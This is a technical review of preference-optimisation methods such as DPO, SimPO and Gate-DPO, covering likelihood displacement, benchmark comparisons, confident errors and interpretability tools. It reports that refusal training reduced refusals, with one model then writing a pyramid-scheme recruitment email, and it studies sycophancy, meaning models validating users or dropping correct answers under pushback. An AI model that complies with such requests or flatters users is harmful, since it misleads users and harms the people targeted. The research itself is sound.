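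In a real network, answers share parameters. Take the extreme case in which training can change only one number, $a$, which measures how agreeable the model is. Raising $a$ by 1 adds 1 to the score of "Yes", subtracts 1 from that of "No" and subtracts 2 from that of "Never", the more emphatic refusal. The only way to widen the margin between "No" and "Never" is to make the model more agreeable:

| Increase in $a$ (and in the margin) | No | Never | Yes |
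|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

The model now ranks the pair more confidently than before and nearly always says "Yes".

### Gradients that point the same way

The general condition takes two lines. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. A small step on one pair moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so with gradient weight $w$ and learning rate $\eta$ the log-probabilities change by

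$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,w\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx\eta\,w\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

While $w$ is positive, the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l>\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. This requires the rejected answer's gradient to be longer than the preferred answer's, however similar their directions, because a dot product can't exceed the product of the lengths.

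Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave the phenomenon its name and worked out what the condition means for a language model's internal states. For one-token answers, a token gains most if its output vector (the vector that turns the model's internal state into that token's score) points along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. In the example, that difference is $-1-(-2)=1$, which is exactly the direction of "Yes". For longer answers they derive a score, CHES, which is cheap to compute:

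$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the sum of the model's final hidden states over the positions of an answer. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. To get this score, Razin and colleagues simplified the exact expression, which gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, by setting every coefficient to one. On average, over 69 per cent of the true coefficients were positive.

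The simplified score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model with DPO on each subset. The preferred answers' log-probability rose on low-scoring subsets, then fell by larger amounts as the score increased. Two cruder similarity measures, edit distance and the similarity of the answers' last hidden states, had no such relation to displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer. Hidden states of different answers nearly always have a positive dot product, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score.

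Razin and colleagues also ran the "No" and "Never" experiment on real models, training each for 100 steps on a single prompt with one-word answers. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. "Yes" gained 0.40 in the first five steps, but by step 25 the lower-case "no" had gained 0.90, so the reversal in meaning was brief. The reported drops are the largest between any two steps of a run, so they can include drops that later reverse. In Gemma-2B, "No" dropped from 0.65 to 0.44 at some stage but ended 0.84 above its starting probability. That isn't displacement by their own definition, which compares the end of training with the start.

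### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The safety experiment is harder to dismiss. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 unsafe prompts. If only one answer was a refusal, it was labelled as preferred; otherwise, a reward model chose between them. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

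After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4 per cent of the training prompts, down from 74.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8 per cent, down from 80.5 per cent. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 48 points for Llama and 59 for Gemma, and some of that probability shifted to compliant answers. For example, the Llama model now wrote an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme when asked for one.

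Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs, prevented the damage, even though the preferred answers' log-probability still fell by 28 points in Llama and 46 in Gemma. Displacement therefore doesn't by itself make a model less safe. The effect on safety depends on where the probability goes. When a pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer, the probability may well go to other refusals.

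Razin and colleagues obtained this result in 2024 on models of up to eight billion parameters, and they don't claim that such harm is universal. Later tests also showed the fall in probability, but its size varied a great deal. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained four models with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. The average log-probability of the preferred answer fell by 11.9 in Pythia-410M and by 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 in LLaMA-7B. These tests didn't repeat the refusal experiment, so they provide little evidence of how often displacement becomes harmful.

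### Gradient-Gated DPO

Mouiche and Bahi trace the problem to the stage of training when the rejected answer is already very unlikely and the loss keeps pushing it down. They build on work by Ren and Sutherland, who called the result the squeezing effect. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last one's log-probability. The gradient step lowers that answer's score by 0.99 and raises the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.90 and 0.09. The new probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle answer has lost about half its probability, although it was not the rejected answer, and the most likely answer has gained.

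This example, like the small classifier in which Mouiche and Bahi reproduce the effect, has no preferred answer to push up. When both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the upward push cancels the proportional terms exactly. In longer answers, the two texts diverge, so each later token has its own context and the terms no longer cancel. Squeezing is therefore a plausible explanation for displacement in ordinary text, but it can't explain the one-token experiments.

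Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the rejected answer's part in the loss once that answer has become unlikely. It works in three steps:

1. Compute $q$, the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities under the current policy.
2. Turn it into a gate between 0 and 1, $\kappa=\sigma\big(50\,(q-0.10)\big)$, and pass no gradient through it.
3. Minimise $-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r_w-\kappa\,r_l]\big)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since the start of training.

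The preferred answer's weight is then $c=\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[r_w-\kappa\,r_l]\big)$ and the rejected answer's is $\kappa c$. An alternative version sets $q$ to the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and the threshold to 0.005.

In the running pair, a rejected answer of 25 tokens at −50 has $q=0.135$, so the gate is 0.85 and little changes. Suppose training has driven it down to −75. Now $q$ is 0.05 and the gate is 0.075:

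| Weight at β = 0.1, rejected answer at −75 | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| Gate-DPO | 0.0480 | 0.0036 |

The gate's push on the rejected answer is no weaker than DPO's at the same point. DPO's loss has saturated because the rejected answer's probability fell so far, which leaves little gradient for the preferred answer too. The gate keeps most of that fall out of the loss, which delays saturation, so the preferred answer's weight is 16 times as large as under DPO. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic's data, the average weight $c$ fell by 44 per cent over the measured stretch of training under DPO and by about 25 per cent with either gate. The loss still saturates eventually because the gate never closes completely.

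The training runs used about 5,000 pairs, five or six epochs and $\beta=0.1$. Mouiche and Bahi then compared log-probabilities on held-out prompts with those before preference training, including the log-probabilities of unrelated and scrambled texts:

| Change on Pythia-410M | Relative margin | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
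| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, mean probability | 8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, tenth percentile | 8.9 | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term by the same scheduled factor for every pair. Cal-DPO adds a separate target for each answer's log-ratio, which at this $\beta$ is +5 for the preferred answer and −5 for the rejected one. These targets constrain each log-ratio, not only the difference between them, and Cal-DPO does nearly as well as the gate.

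Preferred answers gained probability under Gate-DPO in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but the sizes of the changes are less reliable. In a separate sweep on the same model, with what Mouiche and Bahi describe as the same training budget, the fall under DPO was 4.8 instead of 11.9, and the gain under the standard gate was 3.5 instead of 1.2. With that much variation between runs, we can't conclude anything from the difference between the two gates.

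The evidence that the gated models write better text is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts twice and picked the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models' reported win rates ranged from 52.0 to 68.7 per cent, but 60 yes-or-no verdicts cannot produce either figure. Answers from both kinds of model often degenerated into loops.

### A band between two failures

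The gate gives the preferred answer more weight than the rejected one but doesn't calculate how much more it needs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, do. Let the loss push the preferred answer up with weight $w_w$ and the rejected answer down with weight $w_l$. The changes in log-probability per unit of time are

$$w_w\lVert g_w\rVert^2-w_l\,g_w\cdot g_l\quad\text{(preferred)},\qquad w_w\,g_w\cdot g_l-w_l\lVert g_l\rVert^2\quad\text{(rejected)}$$

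The goal is for the preferred answer not to fall and the rejected answer not to rise. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is usually positive, and let $R=\lVert g_l\rVert/\lVert g_w\rVert$. Solving both inequalities for the ratio of the weights gives

$$\rho R\;\le\;\frac{w_w}{w_l}\;\le\;\frac{R}{\rho}$$

Chen and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band. Both answers lose probability below the band and gain probability above it. When the weights are equal, the band's lower limit is the earlier gradient condition.

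If the rejected answer's gradient is twice as long as the preferred one's and $\rho=0.8$, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, so both answers become less likely. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike, and shrinks to a single point at $\rho=1$.

Reward calibration corrects this by steering the ratio to $R$, the geometric middle of the band. It multiplies the preferred answer's gradient by $\sqrt{R\,w_l/w_w}$ and divides the rejected answer's by the same factor, leaving the value of the loss unchanged. In the example, the weights go from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0.71. The preferred answer now rises at a rate of 0.28 instead of falling at 0.6, and the rejected one falls at 0.57 instead of 2.4. The margin therefore grows less than half as fast unless the learning rate is raised.

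The guarantee covers only one pair and an infinitely small step. Real batches contain many pairs, and for speed the implementation estimates gradient lengths from the output layer or the last adapter layers and smooths the ratios over time. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that training enters the band more often. They trained models from Pythia-410M to Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's data. On Pythia-2.8B, uncalibrated DPO and IPO frequently lowered the probability of both answers, and calibration made the intended pattern more common.

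The one large benchmark gain was on Mistral-7B, where calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But uncalibrated SimPO already averaged 36.4, so the gain came from fixing a failed DPO run. The failure is odd because the uncalibrated DPO model scored at about chance on two multiple-choice tests but a normal 37.6 on GSM8K. On Qwen2.5-7B, where no run had failed, DPO gained 0.5 points, well within the standard errors of most of the individual tests.

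### What a supervised term buys

An older remedy adds the supervised loss on the preferred answer, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the preference loss. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the preferred answers' log-probability then rose instead of falling, by 29 points in Llama and 20 in Gemma, and refusal rates no longer dropped. Training on the filtered pairs raised refusal rates further, even though the preferred answers became less likely. The supervised term has to be applied during preference training. Mouiche and Bahi found that after a longer supervised phase beforehand, the fall under DPO was still 12.2, about the same as without the longer phase.

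In the three-answer model with $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the term stops DPO from driving the model to "Yes", but the margin grows by only 0.28. The model ends with "No" at 0.55 and "Yes" at 0.32. With $\lambda=1$, the margin ends 0.17 below its starting value. "Never" also rises from 0.20 to 0.24, because raising "No" through a shared feature raises its near-synonym too.

CPO, which adds the supervised term to a logistic loss without a reference model, gives the preferred answer weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)+\lambda$ and the rejected one $\beta\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$. With $\beta=\lambda=0.1$, the ratio of these weights rises from 3 at a margin of zero to about 150 at a margin of 50, because the preference part shrinks towards zero while the supervised part stays constant. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that CPO often left the band at the top, with both answers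 becoming more likely. The supervised weight $\lambda$ is also awkward to tune. The best value in Razin and colleagues' runs was 0.1 for DPO on Llama, 1 for DPO on Gemma and 1,000 for IPO on both models, partly because the IPO loss has a much larger scale.

### Do loss shape and reference model predict displacement?

Whether the preferred answer starts to fall depends on the gradients and on the ratio of the two weights. The classification's two properties barely affect that ratio. For the running pair, with 20 and 25 tokens, it is:

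| Method | Loss shape | Reference model | Preferred weight divided by rejected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Saturating | Yes | 1 |
| IPO | Non-saturating | Yes | 1 |
| SimPO | Saturating | No | 1.25 |
| KTO | Bell-shaped per answer | Yes | 1.4 |
| CPO, β = λ = 0.1 | Saturating, plus a supervised term | No | 4.2 |

SimPO's advantage comes from its length correction. Removing the reference model from DPO and changing nothing else would leave the ratio at 1, but none of these three papers includes that comparison.

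Loss shape can still affect how far the preferred answer falls, because a loss that stops widening the margin also stops changing the answers' probabilities. Experiments comparing DPO with IPO seem to contradict each other. Mouiche and Bahi found a fall of 1.0 with IPO and 11.9 with DPO. In the refusal experiment, preferred answers fell more under IPO (66 points in Llama and 73 in Gemma) than under DPO (48 and 59), although the spread between Llama runs was about 20 points.

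The settings probably account for much of this. Mouiche and Bahi used a coefficient of 0.1, which puts IPO's target at a relative margin of 5, while Razin and colleagues used 0.01, which puts it at 50. In the three-answer model, a target of 5 lowers the probability of "No" to about 0.01 per cent, whereas a target of 1 would leave it at 28 per cent. A finite target protects the preferred answer only if the margin reaches the target before that answer loses much of its probability.

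On Pythia-410M, IPO also reduced the preferred answers' log-probability less for each point of margin gained, by 0.11 compared with 0.82 for DPO. The two loss functions push in the same direction on a single pair, so that direction can't explain the gap. Perhaps most of the drop under DPO came late, when the rejected answers were already very unlikely. If so, stopping DPO at a margin of 8.5 would have kept the drop about as small as it was under IPO.

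## Does a method's class predict how the trained model behaves?

Xu and colleagues compared the text written by models trained with methods that differ in loss shape and use of a reference model. They trained three open models of eight or nine billion parameters on UltraFeedback with eight preference methods, using five random seeds per method. They scored the models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check without a judge model, such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword.

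| IFEval accuracy (%) | Reference model | Finite target | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO-S | No | Yes | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| TPO-H | No | Yes | 66.4 | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| SimPO | No | No | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| KTO | Yes | No | 64.2 | 60.4 | 72.2 |
| cDPO | Yes | Yes | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| IPO | Yes | Yes | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
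| ORPO | No | No | 52.6 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| Supervised baseline | | | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

Whether a method has a finite target predicts very little here. TPO-S and TPO-H have one and rank highest, but cDPO and IPO also have one and barely improve on the supervised baseline. The absence of a reference model looks like a better predictor, since the three best methods all lack one, but so does ORPO, which ranks last by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that the ranking follows their taxonomy. To reach that conclusion, they count SimPO among the methods with a finite target, which contradicts their own theory, and treat ORPO as an outlier.

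ORPO's IFEval scores varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 7.5 points on Qwen and 6.2 on Ministral) that some of its runs probably failed. Without ORPO, the best and worst methods are 2.7 points apart on DeepSeek, 1.7 on Qwen and 6.2 on Ministral. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so one point is roughly five prompts. The spread between seeds doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

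### Removing the reference, adding a target

DPO, cDPO, SimPO and TPO-S fill the four cells of a two-by-two comparison. Averaged over the three models, their scores are:

| Average IFEval accuracy (%) | No smoothing | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| With a reference model | DPO, 65.9 | cDPO, 64.8 |
| Without a reference model | SimPO, 67.1 | TPO-S, 68.2 |

Removing the reference from DPO adds 1.2 points on average. Smoothing raises SimPO's score by another 1.1 points but lowers DPO's by 1.0. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two changes complement each other. When each change is averaged over both settings of the other, removing the reference adds 2.3 points and smoothing adds 0.05. Smoothing therefore has essentially no effect of its own in this experiment, and whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the reference is removed.

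The paper explains cDPO's worse performance by saying that the frozen reference already bounds DPO's margins, so smoothing only removes useful gradient. Its main experiment contradicts this, since DPO reached a margin of 1,540 with a frozen reference.

SimPO also differs from DPO in its length correction and constant margin. Length matters especially on IFEval, where some instructions prescribe it. Removing only the reference model from the DPO loss would isolate that model's effect, but the comparison doesn't include this variant or the lengths of the models' answers.

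The step from SimPO to TPO-S also changes more than one thing. Xu and colleagues set the margin constant to 0.5 for TPO-S and 1.0 for SimPO. They used $\beta=0.1$ for TPO-S and the original papers' default settings for the other methods, and SimPO's published settings mostly have a $\beta$ of 2 or more. When the preferred answer leads by 4 in log-probability per token, TPO-S's push still has about four fifths of its initial strength, while SimPO's at $\beta=2$ has less than one per cent. If models trained with TPO-S do write better answers, the reason may be that its push hardly fades, whereas a nearby target would make the push fade quickly.

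TPO-S beats SimPO by 2.6 points on Ministral ($p=0.013$), 0.5 on Qwen ($p=0.047$) and 0.3 on DeepSeek ($p=0.36$). If we account for there being three tests, the Ministral gain is convincing but the other two are uncertain. Xu and colleagues claim only that TPO-S is competitive.

### Ranking answers and writing them

The same study measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher log-probability. One set of models trained on mathematical solutions that the models had generated themselves, the other on UltraFeedback's answers from other models:

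| Preference accuracy (%) | Maths: DeepSeek | Qwen | Ministral | UltraFeedback: DeepSeek | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO-S | 73.6 | 72.0 | 59.4 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| SimPO | 72.4 | 69.4 | 58.6 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 60.2 |
| TPO-H | 71.4 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 47.8 | 53.4 | 51.2 |
| KTO | 50.2 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| DPO | 47.0 | 61.0 | 55.6 | 45.4 | 47.0 | 55.2 |
| cDPO | 46.6 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.0 |
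| IPO | 43.8 | 55.4 | 50.8 | 43.4 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| ORPO | 42.5 | 53.8 | 46.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 43.0 |

The gaps are far larger than on IFEval. On DeepSeek's maths data, SimPO leads DPO by 25 points. But the measure favours SimPO, because it depends on the policy's own margin, while DPO trains the margin relative to the reference model. Several methods score below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Length may be part of the reason, because UltraFeedback's preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total log-probability.

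Xu and colleagues call the advantage of reference-free methods robust, and it holds in most columns of their results if ORPO is excluded. But with Ministral, KTO is level with the three leading methods on the maths data, and DPO beats TPO-H by four points on UltraFeedback.

How well a model ranks preference pairs is also a poor guide to how well it writes. On Ministral with UltraFeedback, SimPO ranks pairs slightly better than TPO-S but follows instructions less well. TPO-H ranks pairs worse than DPO but scores more than four points higher on following instructions. On the AIME competition problems, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between margin and accuracy.

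The sweep over smoothing strengths raises further doubt about the finite target. With smoothing between 0.01 and 0.2, the best preference accuracy on DeepSeek stayed between 49 and 52 per cent. Xu and colleagues infer from this that any positive amount is enough. But SimPO, which uses no smoothing, scored 51.2 per cent on the same model and dataset, so by that standard zero smoothing is also enough.

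### What is left after tuning

Default settings are a weak basis for comparing losses, because the best learning rate and $\beta$ differ between losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms Are a Blur*, tuned the methods before comparing them. ORPO and a related method, ASFT, normally combine supervised and preference training in one stage. Both performed about as well as DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 once they were given a separate supervised stage before preference training and a parameter $\beta$ to control the strength of the preference term.

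After tuning, it still mattered whether a loss compares two answers directly or scores each answer by itself. The choice of score, such as a log-ratio to a reference model or an odds ratio, mattered much less, and so did the choice of loss curve. Neither loss shape nor reference model, the two properties in the classification, was therefore a good predictor in this test. The property that did predict behaviour is not in the classification, and it separates KTO from DPO, IPO and SimPO. The result also suggests that ORPO came last in Xu and colleagues' tables because of the training setup.

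The starting model can also shrink or remove differences between methods. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues trained the DeepSeek and Ministral models on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 dialogues, before training them on UltraFeedback's preferences. Without ORPO, the range of preference accuracies on DeepSeek shrank from 12 points to 0.6. DPO rose from 45.4 to 49.0, and TPO-S fell from 55.2 to 49.2. On Ministral, the range shrank from 15 points to about 4, and SimPO scored highest, followed by TPO-H and TPO-S.

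The reported claim that the ranking is preserved is true of the reference-free group on Ministral but means little on DeepSeek, where DPO, cDPO, IPO and KTO all scored exactly 49.0 on every seed. Since the table reports each run's best checkpoint, 49.0 may be the model's accuracy before preference training, which none of the four methods then improved.

The amount of data can change which method scores higher. On MATH, GRPO reached 70 per cent accuracy with 500 problems, compared with 61 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. With 7,500 problems, GRPO fell to 48 per cent while supervised fine-tuning reached 72. Xu and colleagues attribute GRPO's fall to a growing share of groups without a training signal.

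A failed run can also distort a comparison, as it did for the DPO model on Mistral-7B that Chen and colleagues repaired.

### Judges and answer length

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced the method and reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Those gains were measured with the models and settings of the time, and they also depend on the biases of the benchmark's judge model, the best known of which is a bias towards long answers.

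Suppose method A's answers are slightly better than method B's and win 55 per cent of comparisons at equal length, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. Suppose also that each additional token raises the judge's log-odds for an answer by 0.004. If B's answers are 100 tokens longer on average, the log-odds for A fall to −0.2, and A wins only 45 per cent. AlpacaEval calculates its length-controlled win rate by fitting a model of roughly this form and predicting the win rate for answers of equal length. This corrects for length but not for other biases, such as a preference for lists or a confident tone.

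IFEval doesn't use a judge, but it measures something narrower. On Ministral, KTO scores 4.3 points below TPO-S on IFEval, though Xu and colleagues report that KTO leads on chat.

### Confident wrong answers

An error is more dangerous when the model gives no sign of doubt. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted an error as confident if that mean was at least 0.95.

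They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs with three losses. One was a bounded version of DPO,

$$-\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta h,\,M)\big)$$

where $M$ is a ceiling of 3 to 4 that shrinks a little when the reference model is unsure of the first token. Above the ceiling the gradient is zero. At $\beta=0.1$ the push therefore stops at a relative margin of somewhere between 25 and 35, and nothing pulls the margin back, much as with the hinge loss. Below the ceiling the loss is ordinary DPO with the same reference, which makes this a cleaner test of loss shape than any comparison of DPO with IPO or SimPO.

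| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy (%) | Confident errors as a share of all errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,615 | 47.8 | 13.9 |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4 | 13.9 |
| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1 | 13.9 |
| Bounded DPO | 1,580 | 47.7 | 13.6 |

The last column, which follows from the other two, suggests a simpler explanation for SimPO's result than the severe overconfidence that Huang and colleagues attribute to the missing reference. After one epoch, SimPO's model was wrong more often, but the share of its wrong answers that were confident was the same as before training. DPO did not raise that share either. SimPO did lose accuracy in this run, but the run again changes length normalisation along with the reference.

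Tuning matters more than the choice between DPO and SimPO. DPO produced 1,701, 1,630 and 1,595 confident errors with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. SimPO produced 1,687, which is fewer than DPO at the lowest $\beta$ but more than at the other two. Training with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences instead of UltraFeedback gave 1,718. Two DPO runs with the same reported settings differ by 11 errors, but without runs repeated across seeds, it is unclear how large such differences usually are.

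Loss shape begins to matter when training goes on for much longer. After eight epochs on the same 3,000 pairs, ordinary DPO made 2,409 confident errors and its accuracy had dropped to 43.8 per cent, while bounded DPO made 1,559 and stayed at 47.6 per cent. This time the wrong answers did become more confident, with 19 per cent of DPO's and 13 per cent of bounded DPO's above the threshold. One would expect this if a loss that never stops pushing the model does its damage late in training.

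But ordinary DPO stopped after one epoch did about as well as the bounded loss after eight, with an accuracy of 47.6 per cent and 1,630 confident errors. The figures for the epochs in between differ between tables (after three epochs, 1,890 confident errors in one and about 2,050 in another). On Qwen3-8B, where DPO's margins did not grow uncontrollably, the bounded loss made about 3 per cent more confident errors than DPO. The comparison did not include IPO, so it does not show how a loss that actively pulls the margin back would perform.

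These differences are small next to the effect of post-training as a whole. Across five model families, instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models they came from. Huang and colleagues followed this growth through the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an openly documented model built on Llama 3.1:

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong (%) |
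|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 852 | 13 |

Each stage also changed the training data, so the table can't assign the increase to a loss.

Answer length can distort this measure too. In a similar series built on Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The supervised model answered in whole sentences of ten to twelve tokens, while the base model used three. Ordinary words such as "the" or "official" have many alternatives, so they lower the average probability below 0.95 even if the model is sure of the name it gives. The supervised model's uncertainty over the first token was more than a third lower than the base model's. The prompt has an effect of similar size. When Huang and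 colleagues removed the chat formatting, the confident errors of one Mistral model fell from 1,630 to 864 with no change in its weights.

### Agreeing with the user

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. They trained models to answer contested questions as a particular group of Americans would, for example Democrats or people with a low income. They built pairs of answers from Pew survey results, with the preferred answer arguing for the group's most common opinion and the rejected one for a different opinion. Supervised fine-tuning used only the preferred answers, while DPO used both. Four models and 13 groups gave 52 matched comparisons.

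DPO matched the group's opinions better in 83 per cent of cases. The strongest evidence comes from questions on which groups disagree. On these, a model chose its own group's most common answer 29 per cent of the time before training, 38 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 41 per cent after DPO. It chose some other group's answer 29 per cent of the time before training, 30 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 28 per cent after DPO. A loss that lowers the probability of specific answers should produce this pattern.

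Zhao and colleagues then tested for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. They gave the models 200 Reddit posts by people who, other readers judged, had behaved badly. A judge model rated how far each reply validated the poster, accepted the poster's version of events, and avoided a plain verdict. Supervised fine-tuning reduced avoidance of a verdict in all 52 cases, by more than a full point on a five-point scale. It also lowered validation in most cases, but made nearly every model more accepting of the poster's account. DPO changed all three ratings little. It also shifted models less than supervised fine-tuning did toward behaviours that are harmful by definition, such as giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

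Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPO's frozen reference may have kept the model close to its starting point. Another possible explanation is that every training answer, preferred or rejected, argued for one opinion without hedging. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate that style along with the opinion. DPO subtracts one answer's gradient from the other's, so the effect of what the two answers share largely cancels. If so, SimPO and IPO would also leave the style largely unchanged, with or without a reference model, and adding either to the experiment would show which explanation is right. Zhao and colleagues trained each model with one seed and used matched settings for both methods, so a lower learning rate might also have reduced the side effects of supervised fine-tuning.

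Which method comes out ahead depends on how the results are combined. Supervised fine-tuning does best if every fall in a sycophancy score counts as an improvement, because it made the models much blunter, but DPO does best if every departure from the starting model counts as a side effect. Averaging can also hide changes. On a combined score, 9 of the 52 DPO models appeared almost unchanged, although each had shifted by more than a standard deviation on at least one individual measure.

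Changing which answers were preferred could reverse a behavioural effect even when the loss stayed the same. DPO models trained on Democrats' opinions became more validating towards the Reddit posters in three of four cases, while those trained on Republicans' opinions became less validating in all four. Both sets of models trained on the same questions, with the preferred and rejected opinions swapped where the two groups disagreed.

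## What do the methods change inside the model?

Two models can write equally good answers and still compute them differently. Sinha and colleagues used linear probes, sparse autoencoders and crosscoders, which each measure something different, to examine models trained with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, GRPO and KTO. Their results can show whether methods that share a loss shape, or that all use a reference model, change a model in similar ways.

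### Linear probes

A language model processes each token in a stack of layers. Every layer reads a vector of a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of these numbers reveals which answer the judge preferred. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the vectors in one layer at the last tokens of the two answers, the probe predicts

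$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred})=\sigma\big(v\cdot(x_1-x_2)\big)$$

Training adjusts only the probe's weights $v$, not the language model's. Each pair appears in both orders, so a probe that guesses or always chooses the same position is right half the time. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily come from information about quality, because preferred answers in UltraFeedback tend to be longer and a probe that measures length would also beat chance.

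### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property it was trained to detect, while a sparse autoencoder breaks activations into parts without a property chosen in advance. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is difficult because networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, by giving the features directions that are not at right angles. If this superposition hypothesis is right, a single number in the residual stream rarely has a single meaning.

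The encoder, in the form that *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives, computes a list of feature activations $f$ from the residual stream $x$, and a decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Sinha and colleagues allow an average of 64 active features per token, from a dictionary that they report has 4,096 features.

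For the preferred answer about the two medicines, the result might be 3.1 times a "medical warning" direction plus 0.8 times a "formal tone" direction, plus about sixty other terms. The autoencoder produces only the numbers and directions. People name each feature after reading texts that activate it.

### Crosscoders

If one trains separate autoencoders on two models, feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both. Lindsey and colleagues developed it for several layers of one model and then applied it to pairs of models, while *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) follows features through successive snapshots of a model in training. In the basic version for a starting model $b$ and a trained model $a$ that read the same text, each feature has one activation but two decoder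 vectors:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_bx_b+W_ax_a+c),\qquad \hat x_b=D_bf+c_b,\qquad \hat x_a=D_af+c_a$$

Let $d_b$ and $d_a$ be a feature's columns in $D_b$ and $D_a$. The trained model's share of their combined length is

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert d_a\rVert}{\lVert d_b\rVert+\lVert d_a\rVert}$$

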